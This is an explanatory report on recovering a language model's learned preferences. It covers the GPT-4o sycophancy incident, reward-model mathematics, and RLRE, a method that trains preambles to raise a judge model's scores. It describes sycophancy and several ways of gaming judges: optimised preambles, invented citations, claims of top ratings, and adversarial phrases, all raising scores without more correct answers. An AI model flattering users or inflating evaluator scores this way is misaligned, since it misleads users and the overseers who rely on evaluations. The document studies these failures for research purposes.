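# Inferring the Preferences Encoded in a Language Model from Its Behaviour and from Optimised Prompts

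## Preferences, reward models and the ways they can be observed

Developers train a large language model first to predict text from a very large corpus, and then on judgements about which responses are better. The second stage leaves the model with tendencies, such as giving long or short answers, using a warm or blunt tone, and correcting mistaken users or going along with them. An encoded preference is a regularity of this kind, acquired in training, in what a language model chooses or what a scoring model ranks higher. The term implies nothing about feelings. Developers publish some of what they intend a model to favour, but the training data determine far more than anyone writes down, so researchers try to infer the rest from behaviour.

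### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. A full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. The updated model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy.

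OpenAI attributes much of the sycophancy to a new reward signal. During this part of training, the model writes responses, several signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI had added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The model update also changed memory and the freshness of the data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so the clicks are only a likely contributor.

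The review before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model because the other results were positive. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their metrics, and the training used the same kind of feedback, so behaviour rewarded in training would tend to score well in the tests too. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, identifies the underlying error as too much focus on short-term feedback.

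### From raters to comparisons

The clicks were added to an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a rater reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer or a formula for goodness.

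Some of the rater's opinion never reaches the reward model. Anthropic's early work had raters compare two responses on an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other, then reduced each rating to a binary choice for training. Meta kept the strength of preference as an extra term when it trained Llama 2, but dropped the term for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank. The reasons for a choice usually go unrecorded too. The label "chosen" means only that a response was better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

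Raters' choices also reflect things nobody asked them to judge. Lambert notes that raters favour long answers and certain formatting, that a strong first few words can decide a comparison, and that preferences shift as a person labels many examples in a row. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. Lambert relays a related question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person may have a view to defend.

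A reward model's preferences also depend on who the raters are. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained on ratings from two groups, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and one made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The criteria recovered for the user-like group put concrete output, such as code or lists, above accuracy, while those for the experts penalised invented specifics and long menus of options. The two groups judged different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't separate differences in taste from differences in material.

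Many public preference datasets now consist of a strong language model's judgements of other models' outputs. These are cheaper than human judgements, and Lambert reports that in academic comparisons they are about as useful for training. They also have their own biases. For example, GPT-4 favours longer responses and responses that resemble its own.

### From comparisons to a scorer

Developers cannot ask a person to judge each of the very many responses that a model writes during training. They train a reward model to stand in: a language model with a small extra layer that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. The Bradley-Terry model links these numbers to the comparisons. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), then

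P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the rater has a 50% chance of picking A. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to each choice. When A scores 1 point higher, this loss is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Reducing the loss when the rater picks B pushes the two scores closer together.

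The probabilities in this formula depend only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change any probability, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to that prompt. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons also give no direct basis for ranking responses to different prompts.

The single number also hides disagreement among raters. Suppose that 73% of raters always prefer a blunt answer and 27% always prefer a gentle one. Now suppose instead that every rater wavers and picks the blunt answer 73% of the time. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, and the fitted difference is 1, but in the first case the resulting model will consistently displease the 27% who prefer gentle answers. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).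 Lambert describes preference modelling as, at best, a compression of many dimensions into one scalar.

A reward model also inherits values from the pretrained language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. Publicly available reward models differ in many ways at once, so this comparison alone would be weak evidence. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from different base models, controlling the source and quantity of preference data, and found that the inherited differences recurred and lasted. An odd preference in a reward model does not prove that its raters shared it.

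The alternative to a reward model is a judge model, a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare responses. Under a widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge must compare two responses impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and a few other qualities, ignore their length and order, and give a verdict of A, B or tie. A reader can see these criteria but not how the judge weighs them against one another, and length may still affect the verdict despite the instruction to ignore it. Sodhi and colleagues note that written criteria are easy to read and change, but that developers calibrate them on a small set of human preferences, whereas reward models draw on very large ones. Lambert adds that judge models tend to perform worse than reward models on benchmarks that test scoring. Below, "scorer" means either kind of model where the difference does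 not matter.

### From a score to a policy

The language model that writes the responses is the policy, so called because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible texts. Training it to raise its score without limit would go badly, as the scorer is only a proxy and a policy can drift into text that scores well and reads terribly. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. The standard objective is to maximise

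average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they part.

Beta sets how much extra reward the policy must gain to justify one more unit of divergence from the reference model. A large beta keeps the policy close to the reference model except where a little divergence gains a lot of reward, while a small beta lets it move very far away to increase reward.

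This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one average, of r − β log(π / π_ref). Dividing by beta and reversing the sign turns the problem into minimising the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy must therefore be that distribution:

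π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1. The trained policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

To illustrate how much depends on beta, suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken user 10% of the time and corrects them otherwise. The reward model scores agreeing with the user 1 point higher than correcting them, which matches raters who prefer agreement 73% of the time.

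| Beta | How often the optimal policy goes along with the user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

At the bottom of the table, a moderate preference among raters has become a near-certainty in the policy. At the top, the policy still corrects the user in most cases, even though its reward model favours the opposite, because the reference model rarely went along with the user. How often a model does something is therefore a poor guide to what its reward favoured unless one also knows how often the reference model did it. Even then, the policy does not determine the size of the reward, since doubling both beta and every score produces an identical policy. Methods that use the formula to infer the reward from the policy's probabilities are subject to these limits.

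Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. The direction of drift depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward, measured on the model before preference training. With a small amount of optimisation, sycophancy rises if responses that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than responses that do not. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and drift occurred in every configuration they considered. They also derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement.

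Real training only approximates the formula, because it works from sampled responses and stops when the developer decides to stop. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, uses the same mathematics to fit the policy directly to the comparisons, so it leaves no separate reward model to inspect. Lambert notes that it often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, but lowers the chosen one by less. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to kinds of response that the data never covered. Many recent models also go through more than one round of training. Lambert counts nine specialist models merged into Kimi K3 and more than ten into DeepSeek V4, each with its own training, so the finished policy may not be optimal for any single reward.

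A preference that a policy has learned can also get back into the training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions. The habit spread to other modes. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic when developers reuse the model's outputs as training examples or preference data. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, even though it never had the Nerdy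 personality.

### Four things an investigator may want to recover

"What does this model prefer?" can therefore refer to several different things, and the GPT-4o update is a convenient example for distinguishing them.

One is the raters' preferences. For the new signal in that update, the raters were ChatGPT users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An investigator might want to know what they liked in a response, or what they would have liked on reflection a week later. Product designers and social scientists tend to care about these preferences, but a model gives the least direct evidence of them.

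Another kind of preference is the scorer's, which is whatever a particular reward model or judge model ranks higher, regardless of where that ranking came from. A reward model can score answers higher for a feature its raters never cared about, because of its pretraining or because that feature happened to accompany good answers in the data.

The policy's training objective is broader than any one scorer. At OpenAI it combined several reward signals with chosen weights, and in the standard setup it also includes the KL penalty. The April update could have gone wrong without a change in any individual signal. By OpenAI's account, the primary signal still worked against sycophancy but had less influence.

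The last is the policy's own pattern of choice, meaning what the finished model writes or picks, both in training situations and outside them. This is the only one that users see. It reflects the objective, but also the reference model, the training prompts and how far the optimisation ran.

A finding about one of these is only a hypothesis about the others. If GPT-4o praises a bad business plan, the praise might come from users who rewarded praise, a reward model that overgeneralised, a badly weighted mix of reward signals or the text the base model was trained on, and each cause has a different remedy.

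### Kinds of access

Which object an investigator can reach depends mostly on what the developer makes available.

| Access | What the investigator can get | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Responses to any prompt, including the model's choices between options and its statements about itself | Exact probabilities; rare responses may never turn up in a sample |
| Token probabilities | The probability that the policy assigns to a given response, one word-piece at a time | The effect of training, unless the reference model's probabilities are available too |
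| Scorer queries | A score or verdict on any response, including ones written for the purpose | How far the policy took up what the scorer rewards |
| Weights | All of a model's outputs, its internal activations, and the chance to train it further | The raters, and any scorer or training data that the developer kept back |

Outsiders studying GPT-4o in April 2025 had only the kind of access listed in the first row. OpenAI had all four kinds, as well as the training data, but still shipped the update because none of its deployment evaluations measured sycophancy.

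### Three tests of a recovered preference

Suppose an investigator claims that a reward model favours confident answers. The most common check is to use the claim to predict judgements that played no part in forming it, and count how many predictions are right. Random guessing between two responses is right 50% of the time. The best achievable accuracy is often well below 100%, because the judgements are noisy. If every pair in a test set had a true score difference of 1, someone who knew the scores exactly would still predict only 73% of individual raters' choices.

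An experiment by Sodhi and colleagues shows why such numbers are hard to interpret. They searched for a rubric, a set of written criteria, that would lead a judge model to make the same choices as the user-like population. Rubrics fitted to the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out data, and rubrics fitted to the users' raw labels reached about 64%. They attribute the difference to the reward model smoothing out noise in human choices, which is plausible. But their post elsewhere defines accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If both figures use that definition, the rubrics fitted to the reward model had an advantage, and the gap would be weak evidence about which rubric better describes the users.

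Prediction has a more basic weakness, which is that features often occur together. Confident answers may also be longer and better organised, so a claim about confidence can predict the scores of a model that responds only to length. The remedy is to intervene by rewriting a response so that it differs in confidence and as little else as possible, then checking whether the score changes. The goblin case has evidence of this sort. Gizmodo reports that the faulty reward signal gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to otherwise similar answers without them. But making an answer more confident without changing what it claims is much harder than swapping a word, and if the rewrite is clumsy, the clumsiness may be what changes the score.

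Neither check shows whether the investigator has found every preference that matters, because nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's preferences. Researchers therefore train a model towards a planted objective, a goal they have chosen and recorded, and test whether a method can find it. The result is definite for that model, but how well it applies to ordinary models depends on whether preferences that arise by accident are as easy to find as planted ones.

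## Training a model to write preambles that raise a judge's score

An investigator can test a guess about a scorer's preferences by rewriting a response and checking whether the score changes, but this requires having a guess to test. An alternative is to use an optimiser to find what raises the score and then study the results. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to judge models in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one language model to write preambles, the instructions that come before a user's question, so that a second model following them would earn higher scores from a third, the judge. They call the method Reinforcement Learning for Reverse Engineering (RLRE). Despite the paper's title, no human judges anything during the training, so the method searches for the judge model's preferences, which may or may not match people's.

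### The training loop

The preamble generator is the only model that changes during training. The candidate model, which answers the questions, and the judge model, which grades the answers, both stay frozen. For each training question the procedure runs as follows:

1. The generator receives the question along with a fixed instruction to give a student general advice on earning a high mark. The instruction forbids answering the question, because in early trials the generator tended to do that instead of giving guidance.
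2. The generator writes two preambles, p and p′.
3. The candidate answers the question twice, once under each preamble, producing answers c and c′.
4. The judge reads the question and one answer at a time, writes a short critique and gives a score from 1 to 10. It never sees the preambles.
5. The training algorithm takes the difference between the two scores and adjusts the generator so that the preamble behind the better answer becomes more probable relative to the other.

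A preamble's reward therefore depends only on how the candidate responds to it. The score applies to the whole preamble, which can run to 512 tokens (word-pieces), so a single comparison doesn't show which sentence helped. The candidate also samples its answers, so the same preamble might lead to an 8 one time and a 6 the next. Useful patterns emerge only over many comparisons. The longest training run took 1,000 steps of 64 questions, with two answers to each, which comes to 128,000 calls to the judge. Alazraki and colleagues estimate that those calls cost about $500.

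### The objective and the loss

The generator π should write preambles that lead to high scores on average. In symbols, it should maximise

J(π) = average of R(q, c)

where R is the judge's score, and the average runs over questions q, over the preambles p that π writes for each question, and over the answers c that the candidate gives to q under p. The preamble does not appear inside R, and influences the score only by changing which answers are likely.

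The usual KL penalty applies as well, with the untrained generator as the reference model. For a pair of preambles, the score difference and the penalty together give the loss

loss = [ R(q, c) − R(q, c′) − β · (log ρ(p) − log ρ(p′)) ]²

where ρ(p) = π(p) / π_ref(p) is the factor by which training has changed the probability of writing preamble p for this question. A square is zero only when the quantity inside it is zero, so the loss vanishes when

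log ρ(p) − log ρ(p′) = (R(q, c) − R(q, c′)) / β

Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is the squared difference in scores. If c scored higher than c′, an update that reduces the loss has to raise the probability of p relative to p′. Two answers with equal scores cause no update at first. Later, if training has made the generator favour one of the two preambles, a tie pulls it back towards the reference model. The same happens whenever training has raised a preamble's probability further than the score difference justifies.

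The loss is an adaptation of one that Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, devised for fine-tuning language models on any numerical reward. Write ΔR for the difference in scores and D for the difference in log ρ. Their method maximises, for each pair,

(ΔR − (β/2) · D) · D = [ (ΔR)² − (ΔR − β · D)² ] / (2β)

Multiplying out both sides confirms that they are equal. The scores fix (ΔR)², so the only way to increase the right-hand side is to shrink (ΔR − β · D)², which is the RLRE loss. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that exactly one policy reduces this squared difference to zero for every possible pair. It's the optimal policy of ordinary preference training, with preambles in the place of responses:

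π(p | q) = π_ref(p | q) · exp(R / β) / Z(q)

In RLRE, a preamble's score varies with the answer the candidate samples, so the loss can't reach zero on every pair. The policy that minimises a squared error fits the average, so R in this formula is a preamble's average score. The proof also assumes that the training pairs can include any preamble the reference model might write. Real training uses only a tiny fraction of these preambles, so it approximates the result.

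This loss uses the size of the difference between two options' scores, an advantage over methods that record only which option won. Flet-Berliac and colleagues showed this on a toy problem with three options worth 2.5, 2 and 1 points, a beta of 0.5 and a reference policy that picks each option equally often. The formula gives optimal probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. Their method converged on that solution, while a method that used only wins and losses converged on a different one. They had tested their method only on fixed datasets of responses. Alazraki and colleagues instead generated new preambles during training, and believe theirs is the first work to do so successfully with a method of this kind.

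### How weakly the loss constrains the wording

Alazraki and colleagues set beta to 0.03. Suppose that the answer under p scores 8 and the answer under p′ scores 6. If the scores enter the loss unscaled, it reaches zero when the difference in log ρ is

(8 − 6) / 0.03 ≈ 67

These are natural logarithms, so training would have to increase the probability of p relative to p′ by a factor of about 10²⁹. With a beta of 1, the same two scores would require a factor of only about 7.

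In the optimal policy, one extra point of score makes up for a starting probability about 300 trillion times lower. The penalty therefore does very little to stop the generator from writing a strange preamble that it would almost never have written before training, if that preamble scores one point more than a sensible one. The penalty is deliberately weak because a preamble only has to influence the candidate and does not need to read well.

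The factor looks less extreme when spread over a long text. Across 512 tokens, a difference of 67 is 0.13 per token, which makes each token about 14% more likely. A generator can accumulate that much through small changes of phrasing and stay readable. With the same beta, Cohere's Command models wrote mostly fluent preambles, while Meta's Llama often wrote unreadable ones, as the next section describes. The difference for this pair would also reach 67 only if training ran to convergence. The training used a small learning rate and stopped early, when performance on validation questions peaked, so the trained generators may have changed much less.

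Flet-Berliac and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarise Reddit posts and found that values of beta between 0.03 and 0.1 worked well, with 0.06 the best. Below that range, training became unstable and the reward dropped. RLRE's value is at the edge of the range, but the comparison is loose because the effect of beta depends on the scale of the reward, and the trained reward model that scored the summaries has its own scale.

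### Gains on MT-Bench

Alazraki and colleagues trained three combinations of generator and candidate. The judge was always Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. They took training questions from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 prompts on many topics, and tested on MT-Bench, which has 160 questions in eight domains. Half of the MT-Bench questions are follow-ups that ask the model to revise its first answer.

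| Generator | Candidate | Score without preambles | Score with preambles | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 | 0.22 to 1.00 |
| Command R7B | Command R (35B) | 7.83 | 8.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.59 |

With preambles, the smallest candidate scores higher than Command R does without them, and Command R with them scores higher than Llama without them. All three intervals exclude zero, though Llama's barely does.

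Alazraki and colleagues computed the intervals by paired bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples matched scores to see how much the result varies. Such an interval is usually centred near the measured gain, but the interval for Command R is centred on 0.59 while the gain is 0.35, and the one for Llama is centred on about 0.3 while the gain is 0.16. The intervals and the averages may be based on different groupings of the scores. The results are good evidence that the scores rose, but weaker evidence of how much they rose.

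The evidence has two further gaps. Each score is an average over five runs, but those runs repeat only the answering and grading, not the training, so they don't show whether a second generator trained in the same way would do as well. The comparisons also leave out preambles from the untrained generator, so they can't rule out that some of the gain comes from giving the candidate any advice at all, rather than from the judge's feedback.

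The gains are also concentrated in a few domains. Subtracting the scores without preambles from the scores with them gives:

| Domain | Command R7B | Command R | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +3.08 | +1.17 | −0.25 |
| Coding | +1.16 | +0.41 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning | +0.64 | +0.71 | +1.45 |
| Roleplay | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| STEM | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Humanities | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
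| Writing | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Extraction | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.05 |

Maths accounts for about 60% of Command R7B's total gain. Yet when Alazraki and colleagues pooled the maths and reasoning answers of all three candidates, those written with preambles were correct no more often than those written without. Llama's scores fell in maths and coding, and its overall gain comes from reasoning. Each domain contains only 20 questions, so the individual figures are noisy, but scores in writing and the humanities hardly moved for any of the three candidates. The candidates already scored between 8.5 and 9 in those domains without preambles, which left little room for improvement. These gains therefore reveal little about what Command R+ prefers in an essay.

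Llama gained least overall, for at least three possible reasons. It started with the highest score. Alazraki and colleagues tuned the training settings only on the Command R7B pair and reused them for the others, and they suspect that Llama would have benefited most from its own tuning. Llama also comes from a different model family than the judge, whereas both Command candidates come from the judge's developer. The experiment varies all three factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

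### Transfer to other candidates and judges

A trained generator might have learned what the judge rewards, or just a trick for steering one particular candidate. Alazraki and colleagues tested this by giving each candidate preambles from generators trained with the other candidates.

| Candidate | No preambles | Generator trained with Command R7B | Generator trained with Command R | Generator trained with Llama 3.1 70B |
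|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.68 | 7.40 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.01 | 8.18 | 7.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.21 | 8.19 | 8.22 |

Every combination beats the candidate's score without preambles. Llama's score is almost the same whichever generator wrote the preambles. Command R7B keeps about 60% of its gain with preambles from the generator trained with Command R, but only about 17% with those from the Llama generator. A generator therefore seems to learn partly about the judge and partly how to get a particular candidate to produce what the judge rewards. The proportions vary too much between candidates to give a single estimate.

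Alazraki and colleagues also changed the judge to test whether the preferences belong to Command R+ alone, using only Command R7B as the candidate. Its average score rose from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku. None of these judges was used in training, and the gains are between about half and three-quarters of the gain from Command R+. The judges use the scale very differently, with baselines more than two and a half points apart, but all three scored the answers written under preambles higher. Something that Command R+ rewards must therefore also raise scores from other companies' models. The scores alone can't identify what it is. They would also rise if the answers had simply become better, but the researchers checked this with human ratings and found little support for it.

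Results were mixed on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, which uses different questions, compares answers in pairs and reports scores from 0 to 100. With Command R+ as the judge, Command R7B's score rose from 58.3 to 61.8, well beyond the variation between runs. With GPT-4, then the benchmark's usual judge, it rose only from 27.6 to 28.8. Both GPT-4 averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, and Alazraki and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the improvement is within the noise. In the main text, they nevertheless count both results as evidence that the method generalises. The Command R+ result shows that the preambles work on new questions and under another scoring scheme, but the only evidence that they work with new judges comes from the MT-Bench test.

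The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, and many judges now reason at length before giving a verdict. The gains could differ considerably in size with a 2026 judge.

### Editing the answer and retraining the candidate

An attacker can also try to raise the judge's score in two other places. One is the answer itself, which the attacker can alter after the candidate has written it. Alazraki and colleagues tried five alterations from earlier research: lengthening the answer, adding a claim that most people would give it the top rating, adding an invented book citation, showing the judge a draft followed by a polished version, and appending a fixed four-word phrase that other researchers had found by searching a vocabulary.

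For Command R7B, the polished version did best of the five, scoring 7.61 against 7.93 for the preambles. For Command R, it scored 7.95 against 8.18. For Llama, the fixed phrase scored 8.17 and the preambles 8.22, a difference too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. The comparison also favours the preambles, because their generator was trained on this judge's scores, while the phrase came from a search on another dataset. Repeating that search on UltraFeedback would have taken about four billion calls to the judge, so the researchers reused the existing phrase. People who inspected the answers written under preambles rarely noticed any alteration.

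The choice of method also determines what the search can reveal about the judge. Direct edits can produce any text, including phrases that no model would write as part of an answer, so a successful edit may reveal a flaw in the judge that ordinary answers never expose. A preamble can only elicit answers that the candidate can and will write. If a judge gave top marks to answers in perfect verse and the candidate could not write verse, the search would miss that preference. However, the preferences found with a preamble concern the kind of answers that the judge actually grades.

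The other option is to fine-tune the candidate on the judge's scores. Alazraki and colleagues give several reasons for not doing this:

- The generator can be smaller than the candidate, so training it is cheaper.
- The candidate keeps its abilities and much of its usual style.
- One generator can serve several candidates.
- The method works on models that outsiders can query but not retrain.
- A preamble is text that a person can read, whereas fine-tuning spreads what the model has learned over billions of weights.

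The transfer results support the claim about serving several candidates, and the researchers reached their Command candidates only through an API. The last advantage depends on readable preambles, and Llama's were often unreadable. Alazraki and colleagues did not fine-tune any candidate on the same scores, so their paper offers no direct evidence about which approach raises scores or changes the answers more.

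*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports on a Gemma model trained by direct preference optimisation on a judge's verdicts about questions with known answers. In three of five training runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share that were correct did not change significantly. The share of wrong answers that it accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and the answers grew longer.

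The effect carried over to a second judge, the small model Qwen3-4B, as it had in RLRE. On two of the affected runs, this judge accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers, up from 35%. When it had to commit to its own solution before reading the answer, it accepted at most 1% of the same wrong answers. Changing the grading procedure therefore almost removed the preference that the training exploited. Two of the five runs showed no significant effect, so RLRE's single training run for each combination is harder to rely on.

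A higher score from one judge may not transfer to another either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained on scores from an unmodified Qwen3-4B soon scored highly with that judge but improved little when scored by the larger gpt-oss-120b. It also reports that policies trained with other judges reached high benchmark scores by producing adversarial output.

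### Successors in 2026

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of RLRE with current judge models. The closest successor is *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model to write prompts for a frozen gpt-oss-20b. The prompt writer reads the frozen model's attempts at ten questions from a task, each marked right or wrong, and then writes one prompt for the whole task. Its reward is the share of those ten questions that the frozen model answers correctly with the new prompt. Training uses no KL penalty, and a program checks the answers instead of a judge model.

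The trained writer did well against much larger models given the same information. On Enigmata, a set of puzzles, gpt-oss-20b answered 51.6% of questions correctly with the trained writer's prompts, 44.8% with prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 41.4% with prompts from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the figures were 27.5%, 23.0% and 22.2%. Claude Opus 5's prompts did clearly better on PlanBench, a set of block-stacking problems, scoring 58.1% against 46.6% for the trained writer's. The trained writer's prompts also helped models from other families and models six times as large as gpt-oss-20b, which is consistent with the transfer across candidates in RLRE.

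Singhal and colleagues include a comparison with an untrained prompt writer, which RLRE lacks. Before training, the Qwen model's prompts achieved between a third and two-fifths of the trained version's improvement. The tasks and rewards differ too much to apply that fraction to RLRE, but without the same comparison, a good part of RLRE's gains may come from advice that an ordinary language model gives anyway, and we can't tell how much.

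They also found that the frozen model got many questions right, or wrong, whatever the prompt said. Singhal and colleagues excluded these questions from training, which removed up to half the data for some benchmarks. Such questions can't reveal a scorer's preferences in a search through preambles, because no preamble changes the outcome.

*p1* (2026) treats the search for a system prompt as the same kind of reinforcement learning problem. One model writes the prompt, a frozen model answers, and the prompt's reward is its average success over a set of questions. Here too, an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers know this criterion before they start, so there is no hidden preference to recover, but the prompts can reveal which instructions the frozen model needs. These successors confirm that a model can learn to write effective prompts for current systems, but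 they do not show how much RLRE would raise a current judge's scores. Sodhi and colleagues stay closer to the original aim by using reinforcement learning to produce written criteria that match a reward model's choices. This report covers their method after the preambles.

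## What an optimised prompt does and does not reveal

An investigator using RLRE can study both the preambles and the answers that the candidate model writes under them. The judge reads only the answers, so the preambles are indirect evidence about the judge's preferences, and the investigator has to look for the rewarded feature in the answers.

### What the preambles contain

Alazraki and colleagues print nine preambles as representative examples. Three of them are for an MT-Bench question that requests a short email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The generator trained with Command R wrote an outline of the email's structure, tone and content, including the sign-off. The generator trained with Command R7B suggested extra points to ask about, then moved on to trade secrets and the supervisor's possible conflicts of interest. Following that advice literally would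 spoil a short email. The Llama generator wrote one phrase about "a specific example" that a student could use to explain a concept, and repeated it until the preamble ended.

The Command preambles are not a reliable description of what the judge rewards, because the generator's instruction already asks for exam advice and an untrained model would probably give tips on structure and tone too. Without untrained preambles for comparison, a reader can't tell which parts of the advice came from the judge's scores.

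The researchers also gave the generators less input. In one version, they left out the question and asked only for advice on an exam question on an unknown topic. In the other, they left out the instruction as well, so the generator started with only the markers that open its turn.

| Candidate | No preamble | Generator receives question and instruction | Instruction only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
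| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.76 | 7.70 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 8.14 | 8.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 8.19 | 8.18 |

With neither input, the generators achieved 64% of the full gain for Command R7B, 86% for Command R and 75% for Llama. For Command R and Llama, the differences between the three versions are within the run-to-run variation. A generator without access to the question can't produce advice specific to it, so most of the gain must come from something that works across many questions.

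With the instruction alone, both Command generators wrote lists of exam advice, such as reading the question carefully, working step by step, showing the reasoning and organising the answer clearly. These preambles come closest to a statement of the judge's preferences. With no instruction, the preambles no longer resemble such a statement. The Command R7B example is an explanation that the "v" in "v1" stands for "version", and the Command R example is a numbered list of verbs that people confuse, such as "lie" and "lay". The Llama generator wrote long, meaningless strings of characters in both conditions.

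A successful preamble can be fluent without describing the preference behind the higher score, as the note about version numbers shows. The candidate may be copying the preamble's style, for example by answering in numbered steps after reading a numbered explanation, but the experiments don't test this. Alazraki and colleagues gave the candidates random strings as long as Llama's preambles, and the scores did not rise, so the trained strings contain something that random ones lack. For the Command preambles, the equivalent control would be a fluent passage on an unrelated subject, written by an untrained model, but they report no such control.

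### Higher scores without better answers

The answers are better evidence. Command R7B's maths score rose from 3.43 to 6.51 out of 10 with preambles, even though the judge grades maths and reasoning against a reference solution. But Alazraki and colleagues found that, across all three candidates, 44.2% of the maths and reasoning answers were correct with preambles and 45.9% without. Each candidate answered 40 such questions, so the difference is about two answers in 120.

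This figure pools the three candidates, but only Command R7B had the large rise in maths. It could have become more accurate while Llama, whose maths score fell, became less accurate. The human ratings help separate the two because they cover only Command R7B. Machine-learning experts, who did not know which condition each answer came from, rated its answers in every domain on the judge's scale of 1 to 10. Their average rating was 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them, while the judge's average rose by 0.64. The number of "Good" labels fell from 118 to 113, out of 240 in each condition. Maths makes up an eighth of the benchmark, so if its three-point rise had reflected better answers, maths alone would have raised the human average by nearly 0.4.

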